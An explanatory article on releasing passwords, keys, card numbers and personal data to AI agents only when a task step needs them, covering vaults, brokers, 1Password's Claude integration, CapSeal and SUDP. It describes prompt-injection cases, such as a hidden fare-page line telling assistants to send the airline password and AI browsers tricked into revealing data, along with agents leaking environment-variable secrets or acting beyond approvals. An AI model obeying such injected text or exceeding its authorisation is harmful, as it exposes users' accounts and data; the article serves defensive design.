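# Just-in-time release of passwords, card numbers and personal data to AI agents

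## What is just-in-time release, and why not give the agent the secret at the start?

Just-in-time release makes a password, key, card number or personal detail available to an AI agent only when an authorised step of its task requires it. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a web browser or a program interface. Many tasks people want to hand over, from paying a bill to updating a company database, need at least one of these sensitive values, which could do harm in the wrong hands. The value stays in a vault (a protected store such as a password manager) until the step that needs it, then becomes available for that step or for a short period. The opposite is standing access, where the agent has the value, or permission to use it, beyond the step or task that needed it.

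Standing access is easier to build and is still the norm. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, describe the dominant arrangement, in which keys sit in local files or in environment variables (settings that a program inherits when it starts), where the agent's software can read them directly. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) likewise finds that secrets are handled ad hoc, with no standard practice for protecting them.

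### One task, four sensitive values

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight abroad. The task is realistic, since the password-manager company 1Password names travel booking as a job for Anthropic's assistant Claude (quoted in Engadget, *You can now grant Claude access to your 1Password credentials*). Booking the flight requires four sensitive values, each at a different time.

| Step | Value needed | If the value leaks |
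|---|---|---|
| Compare fares on several sites | None | |
| Sign in to the airline account | Password | The user can change it |
| Fill in the passenger form | Passport number | It stays valid until the user replaces the passport |
| Fill in the billing form | Home address | The user cannot take it back |
| Pay | Card number | The bank can cancel the card |
| Save the confirmation | None | |

The agent probably reads most of the unfamiliar web pages during the stage in the first row, when it needs none of the four values. A user who types all four into the opening request exposes them during that stage.

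### What the agent reads, and for how long

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to run. After a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final answer, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

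The model context is the text and images that the model reads at a given step. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so whatever enters the context early is still there many steps later. Codex replaces the history with a shorter version only when its length passes a threshold. A password in the opening request therefore stays in the context as the model visits each fare site, in the same sequence as the text from those sites. Codex labels the items in that sequence by role to indicate how much weight the model should give each one, but these labels don't isolate the items from one another.

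Passwords and keys are dangerous in such a place because they work for whoever holds them. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for one common kind of key, calls this kind of key a bearer token, which any party that holds it can use without further proof of identity. A plain password works the same way unless the site also asks for a second factor. The airline's server opens the account for anyone who sends the right characters, whether that is the user, the agent or a thief.

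### From one bad page to a lost account

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent reads, to make it act against its user. *Security advisory for AI-assisted browsing interactions with the 1Password browser extension* (Hall and Sen, 2026) lists calendar invitations, emails and documents as typical places for such instructions. In the flight example, a fare-comparison page could contain a hidden line telling assistants to "verify the traveller" by sending the airline password to a web address. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker has the password and can still sign in a week later from another country, even if the user has closed the browser and deleted the conversation.

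*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "authorization by exposure" for developers' habit of enabling an agent to do something by putting a reusable secret inside its software. Someone who manipulates the agent briefly can then gain lasting access to the account. If the agent had held no password, the hidden line could have caused only the harm the agent was able to do while it was being fooled, which might still be serious but would stop when the session ended.

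Attackers can also find the secret in more than one place. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces the damage through five stages. First, someone puts a secret into a prompt or a settings file. Copies then spread into the conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. Next, an injected instruction or an ordinary mistake by the model triggers disclosure or misuse. The service then accepts the secret and carries out the action. Finally, because the secret is long-lived, the thief can keep reusing it outside the agent. The copying happens before any attack, so deleting the original message afterwards may leave several copies behind.

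Researchers have shown repeatedly that the trigger works. The security firm LayerX persuaded AI browsers that they were playing a game with its own rules, and all six tools it tested gave up sensitive data. Most of the vendors had not fixed the problem when *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reported it at the end of June. These were demonstrations, not thefts, but *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals are building their own tools.

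Agents can also leak secrets during ordinary work. In *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, Udinmwen (2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find a settings file during a routine code review. It read all of the computer's environment variables instead, and leaked live passwords.

### How common leakage is

The best count so far covers agent skills, which are downloadable packages (usually plain-language instructions with some code) that equip an agent for a particular job. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 17,022 skills, a tenth of those on the marketplace SkillsMP in February 2026. They searched the text and code for signs of credential handling and found 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment containing fake keys, three times under normal conditions and three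 times with a hostile instruction hidden in the material the skill processed. Three reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously and compared each one's behavior with its description.

They confirmed leakage in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Of these, 83 were malicious and the other 437 were carelessly written. Among the carelessly written skills, 200 leaked in normal use and 237 leaked only after processing a hostile instruction.

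The most common fault, accounting for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the careless skills, was that developers printed values to the screen while testing their code and forgot to remove the line. In a conventional program, the printed key might go no further than a screen or a log file. But agent software captures printed output and adds it to the model context, where a later question or an injected instruction can lead the model to reveal it.

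The 3.1% is the share of published skills on one marketplace, not a user's chance of losing a key. It counts every skill equally, however many people install it, and the keys in the tests were fake. The figure may also be somewhat low, because the initial keyword search would have missed secrets in unfamiliar forms. Still, it shows that leaks occur in skills anyone can install. These leaks are hard to undo. After developers deleted credentials from their own code, the credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of it. Only cancelling the key at the service that issued it makes those copies harmless.

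### Three ways to supply the value

There are broadly three arrangements for getting a sensitive value to the place that needs it:

1. Handover at the start: the agent receives the value with the task and keeps it throughout.
2. Handover at the step: the agent receives the value when a step requires it, ideally in a form that soon expires.
3. Brokered use: a broker, meaning a trusted program that holds or fetches the secret, performs the permitted action for the agent, which never reads the value.

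People use "just-in-time" both for handing over a secret at the step that needs it and for brokered use, which causes confusion. Lynch and Panchal use it for timing in *Secure AI agent authentication using HashiCorp Vault dynamic secrets*, where the vault generates a short-lived database credential when a request arrives, with permissions that match the user's role. A separate tool server in their design fetches and holds the credential, so the model doesn't need to read it, but "just-in-time" means only that the credential is new and short-lived. *Secure your Codex workflows without exposing secrets*, a post by 1Password community manager 1P_Blake (2026), uses the same phrase for credentials that also stay outside the model's context. A buyer comparing two "just-in-time" products therefore has to ask both when the secret becomes available and who can read it.

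Giving the agent a secret only at the step that needs it shortens the time the secret is exposed. In the flight booking, the fare sites could not extract the password because the agent had not yet received it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) argues that if the credential also expires quickly and covers a single task, an attacker who steals it has little time to use it and limited access.

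However, the benefit depends heavily on the kind of value. A database can issue a new credential that expires in ten minutes, but a passport number stays valid for years, and once the model has read it on the passenger form, it stays in the context for the rest of the task. An ordinary airline password is nearly as bad, since it works until the user changes it. Releasing such values late protects them before the release but does little to protect them afterward.

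Brokered use closes that gap because the agent never reads the secret and so cannot repeat it. 1Password offers this when Claude signs in to a website: the agent asks for access, the user approves in the 1Password app, and 1Password fills the credentials into the page without passing them through the model. Yu and colleagues go further and propose a protocol in which the user authorises one specific operation at a time.

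An agent can still take harmful actions without seeing the secret. An injected instruction could make it book the wrong flight through a secure payment system, for example. Kenney and colleagues, who work for the company whose vault they tested, scored several threats before and after brokered use by multiplying likelihood and impact, each on a scale of one to five. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12, and a connection with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. These scores are their own judgements, not measurements, but the pattern is what one would expect, because keeping the secret from the agent protects against theft but doesn't limit the agent's actions, which need a separate control.

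A vault can also become standing access if it is left open. Researchers at the security firm Zenity showed that a misled AI browser, Perplexity's Comet, could take over the password manager 1Password when the user had already signed in, and could change passwords while showing the user harmless output. CyberScoop reports that a fix followed in February 2026. Hall and Sen point out that the attack broke none of 1Password's encryption. It didn't need to, because the browser already had the powers of a signed-in user.

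### Where the idea comes from

Just-in-time release builds on the principle of least privilege, which is much older than language models and under which every program should get only the privileges its job requires. *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics* (Saltzer, 1973), a note on an early shared operating system, credits the principle to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Just-in-time release limits when a program holds a privilege as well as which privileges it gets, because it may no longer need one that was necessary a minute ago.

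Temporary administrator rights follow the same logic. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* gives least privilege as the reason for the Unix command sudo and User Account Control in Windows, which let someone use administrative powers for one task and then drop them. Companies extended the practice to their staff, so an engineer might request access to a live system for an hour instead of holding it all year. Most other people know the idea from phone apps. Android apps used to ask for all their permissions at installation. Since Android 6.0, released in 2015, they have had to request sensitive ones, such as access to the camera or location, while running.

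*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) recommends checking authorization at every tool call instead of trusting the agent broadly at the start. The paper does not present this principle as new, but here the requester is an agent rather than a person. An engineer who types sudo generally knows why, whereas an agent's request for the airline password may have come from the user or from a sentence on a stranger's web page.

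### The price of asking

All this checking works against the reason for having an agent. According to Kromhout van der Meer and Menke (2026), in *1Password is now a trusted access layer for OpenAI's Codex*, developers must either stay in the loop and slow the work down or grant access and risk exposing secrets. The Next Web's *1Password lets Claude log you into websites without ever seeing your passwords* describes the same choice for consumers, who at any login page have had to either give the agent their password or take over themselves.

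If the agent booking the flight needs approval before every release, the user is interrupted four times during a task they delegated to save time. Each interruption gives the user a chance to catch a fraudulent request, but it can also stall the work. If the user is in a meeting, the agent may be left waiting at the sign-in page while the fare goes up. A person who has to approve many requests may also stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue.

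Some checks require nothing from the user. The 1Password browser extension compares the site's address with the saved one before it fills in a password, and withholds the password if they don't match. Hall and Sen explain that the extension also asks the user to confirm before it fills in card numbers and contact details, because a matching address doesn't show that the user wants to buy a particular ticket.

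## How can an agent sign in with a password it never sees?

The airline password is the easiest of the four values in the flight booking to keep from the agent, because the agent only needs the account to be open. Another program can type the password, as long as the agent can't read the page while the password is on it. *1Password for Claude* (Cohen and Culea, 2026) announced a product of the same name that works this way, and 1Password has published its design in some detail.

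### One sign-in, step by step

The product needs a desktop app and a browser extension from both 1Password and Anthropic on the user's Mac. The user first pairs the two desktop apps. 1Password uses the Mac's code-signing system to check who sent the pairing request. Code signing ties a program to its publisher through a cryptographic signature. The signature must be valid, the program must be on 1Password's list of partners, and the publisher must be Anthropic's verified developer team, so a malicious program that merely calls itself Claude fails. The user then confirms the pairing, and 1Password remembers it for later tasks.

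Pairing only lets Claude ask for logins. For each new agent session, the Claude app gives 1Password an identifier, and 1Password creates cryptographic keys for that session alone. Every request must include proof that the sender has those keys. Browser extensions can message one another, and 1Password assumes that any of them might try to obtain a login this way. An extension without the keys can't get a login, and one Claude session can't use a login that the user approved for another.

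Suppose the agent now reaches the airline's login page. It sends 1Password a request that names the site and may include a short reason, such as "sign in to book the flight". The agent may already have read a hostile fare page, so an attacker could have influenced the wording. 1Password therefore treats every field of the request as untrusted. It searches the vault for logins that match the request and shows the request to the user as plain text, so nothing in it can trigger the release of a password or imitate 1Password's own windows.

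The prompt appears in the 1Password desktop app with the matching login already selected. The user can approve it, pick a different login, add others or refuse. Approval requires a fingerprint or similar check. Plain text prevents a forged window, but a hostile page could still lead the agent to give a convincing reason for requesting a login. The user would have to notice that the task doesn't need it.

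After approval, the desktop app encrypts the login and sends it to 1Password's browser extension through a relay on the same Mac. The relay cannot read or alter the login. The extension keeps the login encrypted in memory and never writes it to disk. Claude receives the item's title, the username or email address, and the websites saved with it, so it can choose between two airline accounts, for example.

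The extension then runs its usual address check, which protects a user who has hastily approved a sign-in on a fake airline site. But 1Password says the extension checks only the main domain by default, so it can suggest a login saved for auth.example.com on support.example.com too. If an attacker gained control of a neglected subdomain of the airline's site, the check might not stop the password from going there. 1Password acknowledges malicious subdomains as a remaining risk of its autofill.

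The riskiest moment is the fill, when the password is in the page. A password box shows dots, but software that reads the page's contents can get the real characters, and one-time codes often appear as ordinary digits. Claude therefore stops reading and tracking the page until 1Password reports a result. Meanwhile, 1Password fills in the form, submits it and verifies that the submission happened. If it succeeded, the password has left the page before Claude looks again. If it failed, 1Password clears every value it filled in before reporting the failure, so that an unresponsive login button doesn't leave the password in the form for Claude to read.

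The scheme depends partly on Claude's own software to stop reading when it should. 1Password also relies on the Claude app to represent its sessions accurately. It accepts the risk that a compromised Claude app could send false requests, because the user would still have to approve each release. It doesn't claim to protect a Mac on which an attacker can already run programs as the user. It also can't control what the airline's site, or any script on the login page, does with a password after submission. All of this comes from the company's description of its own design, which can't show how well the software withstands an attack.

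### How long an approval lasts

1Password says the product has no standing approvals, since every new agent session requires a new prompt. Within a session, though, the extension holds an approved login until the agent signals that the task is complete or the browser closes, and for nine hours at most. The nine-hour cap limits the damage if a stuck or hijacked agent never sends the signal.

This puts the product somewhere between a single-use release and standing access. If the airline's site signs the agent out after twenty idle minutes, the earlier approval presumably covers signing in again. The user avoids a second prompt, but if an attacker misleads the agent in the fifth hour, the agent may not need a new approval either.

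Another protection, called Agentic Mode, removes the password manager's suggestions and notifications while an agent controls the tab, so that the agent can't click on them. Cohen and Culea say that this works even for people who have never connected 1Password to Claude. According to 1Password's setup guide, the user can't use the extension to sign in to other websites while this mode is on. To use the extension again, the user has to close the group of tabs that Claude is using.

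According to the same guide, buttons such as "Sign in with Google" may not work, and the product doesn't support passkeys. Passkey support would help because a passkey signs a challenge from the website with a private key that never enters the page, so the agent would have no password to read. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* adds that the product, still a beta for paying customers, doesn't support credit cards or identity details. For the flight booking, it covers only the password, not the other three values.

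### From one partner to many

The first version appeared in October 2025 and worked with Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for agents. *Closing the credential risk gap for AI agents using a browser* (Wang, 2025) describes an encrypted channel between the device where the user approves a request and a copy of the 1Password extension in the remote browser. The agent can't read the login, but the login travels to a machine the user doesn't control. With Claude, the login stays on the user's Mac until the form goes to the website. The first version was for businesses, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it logged when, where and how an agent used each credential.

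On 22 October 2026, 1Password announced 1Password for Agents, which extends the idea to agents from several companies. The announcement (1Password, 2026) describes most of these integrations in the present tense, but according to the product page, only two of the new ones had begun to reach users.

| Agent or platform | Status at the October 2026 launch |
|---|---|
| Browserbase | Introduced in early access in October 2025 |
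| Claude on a Mac | Introduced in July 2026; in beta |
| Meta's Muse and SpaceXSI's Grok Bot | Rolling out "over the coming days" |
| Claude Duet, ChatGPT Work and dots, Town's Townie | Announced |
| Browser Use, Perplexity and others | Named as partners, with no date |

Hall (2026), in *1Password launches solution for safely using logins with AI agents*, also reported that the platform would start with Muse and Grok Bot and that there was a waitlist. Anthropic's chief product officer, Ami Vora, said in the announcement that 1Password would "soon" complete sign-ins for Claude Duet, so that integration was not yet available either, although the older one for Claude on a Mac already worked. McNeal (2026) noted in *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access* that the new integrations are for individual and family accounts.

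The basic sequence is the same across the platform, and a digital key identifies each agent. But the product page says the frequency of approval requests may vary by integration, so the session rule and nine-hour cap in the Claude documentation may not apply to Muse.

### Taking over, placeholders and Chrome

The simplest alternative is for the user to take over the browser and type the password. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025, paused at login pages and asked the user to take control. OpenAI said Operator took no screenshots while the user was typing. This method requires no vault, and the user can also enter a text-message code or solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots.

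A takeover can still expose the password. Operator's browser ran on OpenAI's servers, so the user's typing had to reach those servers, and the user had to trust that recording had stopped. Handing control back to the agent is also risky, because its next screenshot may show the password if the login failed and the user had clicked "show password". 1Password's procedure for a failed login clears the form, but in a takeover the user has to remember to do it.

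Takeover also requires the user to be there. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Finally Get Access Without the Password* argues that this defeats the point of having an agent. Wang says that users often give the agent their credentials instead, so that it doesn't stop mid-task. She gives no figures and works for a company that sells the alternative, but it is easy to see why users would do this.

According to its documentation, Browser Use, an open-source library that lets a model control a browser, uses placeholders for passwords. The developer gives the library each placeholder and its real value, such as `x_password` for the airline password. The model reads only the placeholder. To fill in the password box, it outputs an instruction to type `x_password`, and the library substitutes the real characters just before they go into the page. The library also replaces those characters with the placeholder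 wherever they appear in text it returns to the model.

This works without anyone at the keyboard, which suits a developer who wants to run the same job every night. But it has several weak points:

- **Screenshots.** Replacing text does nothing to an image. The password box will normally show dots, but a username, a one-time code or a password that the site displays openly may be legible. The documentation warns about this, and a developer can turn off the model's use of images, at the price of making some pages harder for it to navigate.
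- **Altered text.** A search for the exact password can miss a copy that the website has encoded differently, for example inside a web address.
- **The wrong site.** If the developer hasn't tied the placeholder to the airline's domain, an injected instruction could make the agent type `x_password` into an attacker's form. The library would then send the attacker the real password, although the model had never read it.
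- **The developer's own computer.** The real values have to be somewhere that the library can reach. An agent that can also run commands or read files on that computer may find them there.

The third weakness is probably the most serious, because the password leaks even though the substitution works as intended. A system that keeps a password out of the model context also has to check where the password goes. In 1Password's design, the extension checks the destination against the websites saved in the vault. With a placeholder library, the developer has to correctly limit which sites can receive the password.

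Google's agent in Chrome is closer to 1Password's approach, except that Google makes the browser, the agent and the password manager. In December 2025, Google said that the agent would ask the user before signing in with a password saved in Google Password Manager, and that the model had no direct access to stored passwords. But a model could also read a password from a filled form, for instance in a screenshot taken after a failed login, so Chrome's agent also needs some equivalent of the pause and the clearing step in 1Password's design.

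Companies can apply the same idea outside the browser by having a broker attach a service key to an agent's request.

### What the agent can do after signing in

The main objection to all these designs is that an attacker who controls the agent doesn't need the password once the account is open. After login, the airline's site gives the browser a session cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends with each request to show that the user has signed in. The agent works in that browser, so it could do anything the user can do in the account, such as cancel a booking or spend air miles. It may also be able to read a passport number or home address saved in the account, even if the vault protects its own copies.

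In its security documentation, 1Password limits its guarantees to storing, approving, delivering and filling in credentials, and leaves the agent's behavior on the website to the agent product's own safeguards. On the product page for the newer platform, 1Password warns that an agent may see information or take actions in the account, and advises users to review the task and the account before approving access. Anthropic warns that browser-based AI "still carries risk" even with the integration.

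The cookie is also a kind of bearer token. Tools that control a browser through its developer interface can often read cookies, so an attacker could try to steal the cookie instead of the password if an agent has such a tool. Many sites end a session after a while or when the user signs out, but until then a stolen cookie may let the attacker into the account from another computer.

Hiding the password from the agent prevents some harm, including on other sites where the user has the same password. A misled agent can usually do harm only until the session ends, but a few minutes in an account can be enough to create lasting access, for example by adding a recovery address or a rule that forwards the user's email. Some websites ask for the password again before such a change. That helps if the user has to step in, but it may help less if the password manager still treats the login as approved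 for that session.

Hiding the password from the agent therefore protects some accounts more than others. The password may be the most valuable thing an attacker could take from a shop account with no saved card, but with a bank or email account, the attacker can do most of the damage in one session without learning the password.

### What banks do about agent sign-ins

Whether an agent may sign in also depends on the website's rules. Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that major US banks were detecting unauthorized third-party agents in customer accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent permission and the login details, but most banks require people to log in to their accounts themselves. In other cases, agents contacted call centers or seemed to act independently of the customer's instructions.

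Morgan Stanley has begun to block third-party agents, according to Mills's sources, while JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi are restricting them. Barmann (2026) reported in *Banks Are Freaking Out Over Personal AI Agents Accessing Customer Accounts* that banks are also rewriting their terms of service to ban agents such as Muse. Muse is one of the two agents that 1Password's new platform started with, so a customer could follow 1Password's instructions and still break their bank's terms.

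Mills relies largely on unnamed sources and doesn't say how many cases there were. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". The report is good evidence that banks are worried and have started to act, but it doesn't show how often agents have harmed customers.

Hiding the password from the agent does little to help the bank tell whether the customer authorised the agent's activity. The bank's server receives the same characters whether the customer types them, the agent types them or 1Password fills them in. The user's approval and the agent's digital key are useful evidence of who authorised what, but in the designs described here they go to 1Password, not the bank. Mills's sources said many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity, and one executive described difficulty telling an authorised agent from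 one that had gone rogue.

Transmit Security's *Blinded by the AI Agent* (2025) explains that banks recognise returning customers partly by their browser, operating system and cookies, and may treat a login from an unfamiliar device as a higher risk. The company sells fraud-detection products and has an interest in making the problem look urgent, but the practice it describes is ordinary. This suggests that an agent in a remote browser is more likely to arouse suspicion than one in the customer's usual browser. In either case, the bank may refuse the login even if the user approved it and the password manager supplied the right password.

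Several bank executives told Mills that customers will want to use agents and that the industry needs a middle ground. Most banks have authorized or are moving towards read-only access, which they already offer to budgeting apps such as Quicken. An agent with this access could check whether the user has enough money for the flight, but it couldn't move any.

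## How can an agent use a service without holding its key?

Many agents reach a service through its API, the interface it offers to other programs, rather than through a login page. Each request carries a key that identifies the caller. Suppose a travel agency's support staff use an agent that looks up bookings in the agency's database and changes flights through an airline's API. The work requires a login for the database and a key for the airline's API.

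A separate program, called a broker, can add the key to the agent's API requests, much as a password manager fills in a password on a web page. Once 1Password has filled in a login, the agent can click on anything in the account. A broker can check more because each API request has a defined structure, which the broker can inspect before adding the key.

### Credentials that expire

The simpler method is to use a short-lived credential. In the HashiCorp Vault pattern that Lynch and Panchal describe, an employee first signs in with the company's identity provider and receives a token listing her name and groups. The agent exchanges this token for a second one that names both her and the agent. The tool server that runs the agent's queries presents the second token to Vault and gets a database login limited to what her groups may do.

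Because the request includes both names, the company can later trace a query to the person who asked for it. Lynch and Panchal acknowledge that the database has to handle more connections and that the agent can't get a login when the vault is down. A company can instead share one login among several sessions and have the vault change it periodically, but then the logs may not show who did what.

Even a short-lived credential lets an agent do anything the credential permits until it expires. In Lynch and Panchal's worked example, a user called Bob asks the agent to list all products, and the vault issues a login that can both read and write to the database, because Bob's permissions cover both. If a product description contained a hidden instruction, the agent might ask the tool server to change records, and the database would accept the change as Bob's. The tool server would stop this only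 if its developers had chosen not to offer that operation.

A shorter lifetime does little about this, since a program can send a harmful request in under a second. Some services also set a minimum lifetime. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) used 60-second tokens for Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, but Amazon's cloud service issues its temporary credentials for at least 15 minutes.

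Narrower permissions help more. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a broker that issues a new token whenever one agent hands part of a task to another. The new token must carry fewer permissions than the old one, and it works only for the program that received it. In their simulation of 2,000 handovers in a system with 8,100 possible actions, a hijacked helper agent could reach all 8,100 with an ordinary token but only 1.5 on average with a narrowed one.

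That average reflects the small tasks in the simulation, but the principle holds for a system of any size, because the damage depends on the task, not on everything the first agent could do. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds. Dantuluri and Sundi also found that three common frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) have no such limits built in, so developers have to add their own. Both work for VotalAI, which sells a related product.

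### A broker that sends the request itself

CapSeal, the system that Jin and colleagues propose, keeps the credential away from the agent's software altogether. The agent asks for permission to make a particular kind of request, and a broker on the same computer makes the request for it. The process has six stages:

1. Registration: the agent's software opens a session. The operating system tells the broker which process is connecting, so another program can't pass itself off as the agent.
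2. Capability request: the agent states what it wants to do and names the stored key that the action requires.
3. Policy evaluation: the broker allows the request, denies it or asks for further approval. If it allows the request, it returns a handle, which is a reference that works only in that session.
4. Invocation: the agent sends the handle with the contents of its request. It adds a sequence number, a random value and the time, so that nobody can record the message and send it again.
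5. Mediated execution: the broker checks the message against the limits of the grant, adds the key and sends the request to the service.
6. Audit export: the broker produces proof of the transaction from a log that reveals any later tampering.

Jin and colleagues give the example of a request to a language-model service, with limits on four parts of it.

| Part of the request | What the grant allows | What the broker would refuse |
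|---|---|---|
| Method | POST, which submits data | DELETE |
| Host | api.example.com | An attacker's server |
| Path | /v1/chat/completions | A page of account settings |
| Body | The fields of a chat request | Data with a different structure |

The host limit keeps the key from going to the wrong site, which can happen with a carelessly configured placeholder library. The body limit is less common and less complete. It checks the form of the data, so a well-formed request to move the wrong passenger to another flight could pass unless the grant also named the booking.

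CapSeal is stricter with SSH, the standard way to run commands on another computer. Developers often set up a forwarding connection that lets a program sign in with an SSH key without reading it. CapSeal forbids this because a misled agent could use the key for other sign-ins. Instead, the broker runs the command itself and limits the remote machine, the user account, the opening words of the command and the number of arguments. It also checks the remote machine's key, in case an attacker has redirected the connection.

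### What the tests of brokers found

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two set-ups that gave the agent the secret directly. They used scripted prompts designed to make the agent reveal a key or use it somewhere it shouldn't. For web requests, the leakage rate was 1.0 in both direct set-ups and 0 with CapSeal. No system leaked a key over SSH, so the SSH tests couldn't show an improvement.

The leakage result follows from the design, so it is less informative than whether the limits on method, host and path stop misuse. The test shows no advantage for CapSeal in preventing misuse, because the attacks failed even without it. The rate of unauthorised use was 0 for all three systems, with an upper confidence limit of 3.7%. Every system also completed all the legitimate requests.

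CapSeal added little delay, with a median of 0.149 milliseconds for a web request and 0.208 milliseconds for a remote command over 500 measured trials of each. These figures cover the broker's work on a local connection and exclude time spent on the language model, the initial SSH sign-in and any human approval. CapSeal doesn't protect against an attacker with full administrative control of the computer, who could read the key from the broker's memory.

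Kenney and colleagues tested their employer's product, Corvic Security Vault, in September 2026. They ran code inside the product's isolated environment and looked for the key in 20 environment variables, 12 common file locations and the headers of their own outgoing request. They also called three "echo" services, which send back whatever they receive, to see if the vault would attach the key to a request for the wrong site. As a control, they made a call to GitHub that needed the key.

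All 16 checks gave the expected result. The GitHub call succeeded, and the key appeared nowhere else. A second connection, to an economic data service, failed because someone had set up the vault to send the key in a header, but the service expected it in the web address. No secret leaked, but the agent couldn't complete its task.

Sixteen checks by the vendor's own staff can show that the basic separation works, but not how well it withstands a determined attacker. Kenney and colleagues didn't test what happens when a permitted site redirects the request to another address, or when an attacker has taken over a permitted site.

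### One approval for one operation

A broker with a fixed policy may let a hijacked agent do anything the policy permits, as often as it permits. Yu and colleagues designed the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol (SUDP) to let a user authorise a single operation instead. They aim to keep the agent from ever gaining reusable authority, which they define as the ability to cause more than one operation at a service by holding the secret or anything derived from it that the service accepts.

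A short-lived database login counts as reusable authority under this definition because it works for many queries before it expires, so Yu and colleagues rate HashiCorp's pattern as failing to keep credentials from a compromised agent. The two sides probably disagree because Lynch and Panchal treat the tool server as a secure layer, whereas Yu and colleagues count any software that the model's output can steer as part of the agent.

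They list seven properties that a system should have:

| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Authorization verifiability | Every action traces back to an approval by the user |
| Operation binding | An approval for one action can't set off a different one |
| Use boundedness | The agent can't exceed the approved time or number of uses |
| Confidentiality under requester compromise | An attacker who controls the agent can't get the secret |
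| Confidentiality under storage breach | An attacker who copies the broker's stored data can't get the secret |
| Confidentiality under runtime-memory compromise | An attacker who reads the broker's memory while it works can't get the secret |
| Rotation forward secrecy | A secret stolen in one period doesn't expose those of other periods |

The top four are enough to solve the problem as Yu and colleagues define it, and the other three protect against stronger attackers.

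Suppose the travel agency's agent proposes to move one passenger from a Tuesday flight to a Wednesday flight. The broker turns the proposal into a precise description with an expiry time and a number of permitted uses, and adds a random value that it will accept only once. The staff member's own trusted device, which the agent can't control, shows her this description. If she approves with a passkey, the device signs this value:

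$$\beta = H(\text{label} \,\|\, r \,\|\, H(o))$$

Here $o$ is the description of the operation, $r$ is the single-use random value, and $\|$ means the items are joined. $H$ is a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the input changes. If the agent changed Wednesday to Thursday after the approval, the broker would calculate a different $\beta$ and the signature wouldn't match.

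The signed approval is the grant. It also carries a key that the broker needs in order to open its own store. The broker encrypts the stored secrets, $M$, with a key $K$, and then encrypts $K$ with another key, $W_c$, for each passkey $c$ that the user has registered:

$$C = \mathrm{Enc}_K(M), \qquad [K]_c = \mathrm{Wrap}_{W_c}(K)$$

The user's device derives $W_c$ from the passkey:

$$y_c = \mathrm{PRF}_c(\eta_c), \qquad W_c = \mathrm{KDF}(y_c;\ \eta_c,\ \text{context})$$

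$\eta_c$ is a random number that doesn't need to be secret, and $\mathrm{PRF}_c$ is a function that only the passkey can compute. $\mathrm{KDF}$ turns the result into an encryption key tied to that passkey and version. The broker keeps $C$, $[K]_c$ and $\eta_c$ on disk, but not $W_c$ by itself, so someone who copied the disk couldn't decrypt the secrets without the user's passkey. The extra layer of encryption also lets the user add another passkey without re-encrypting all the secrets.

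When the grant arrives, the broker checks the random value, the expiry time and the signature. It then uses $W_c$ to recover $K$, decrypts the secrets and picks out the airline key. It sends the request and returns only the result to the agent.

The broker briefly holds the airline key in memory, so software alone can't guarantee confidentiality against an attacker who can read that memory. That property requires a trusted execution environment, hardware that keeps part of the computer's memory unreadable to everything else on the machine. Yu and colleagues prove that SUDP has the other six properties under stated assumptions, one of which is that the description includes everything that affects what the service will do. If it left out the fare difference, the staff member could approve a change without knowing that it cost £400.

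A complete call through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds, compared with 0.45 for a direct call. The test used software in place of a passkey device and did not include the time a person needs to read and approve the request, which is likely to be thousands of times longer. For frequent, low-risk work, the user can sign a standing grant that covers many uses. The agent still never sees the key, but a hijacked agent can repeat the permitted operation until the grant expires.

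### When the facts change after approval

An approval can be genuine and still be out of date when the agent acts on it. A manager might approve a flight change and withdraw the approval two minutes later, while the agent is still preparing the request. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) looked for this problem in published security notices for the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. Seventeen notices met his criteria, all for flaws that the vendors have fixed. In five, an approval survived a change that should have cancelled it. In one, OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. In the other twelve, the product did something the approval didn't cover, even though nothing had changed.

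The 17 notices show that the problem occurs in software people use, but not how common it is across products, because 13 of them concern OpenClaw.

Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization, which checks permission at the moment the action takes permanent effect. The service must have one complete justification that is valid at that moment: the approval is still in force and names this exact action, the facts it relied on are still true, any steps it depends on have finished, and the agent is using a permitted route. The service checks and writes in one indivisible step, so nothing can change in between.

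Requiring one complete justification stops a system from combining parts of different approvals. Suppose a manager approves a change to version 7 of a booking. The booking then moves to version 8, and she approves the change again but withdraws this second approval. A system that checked each fact separately would find an approval still in force (the first) and a correct version number (from the second), so it would allow the change even though no approval in force covers version 8.

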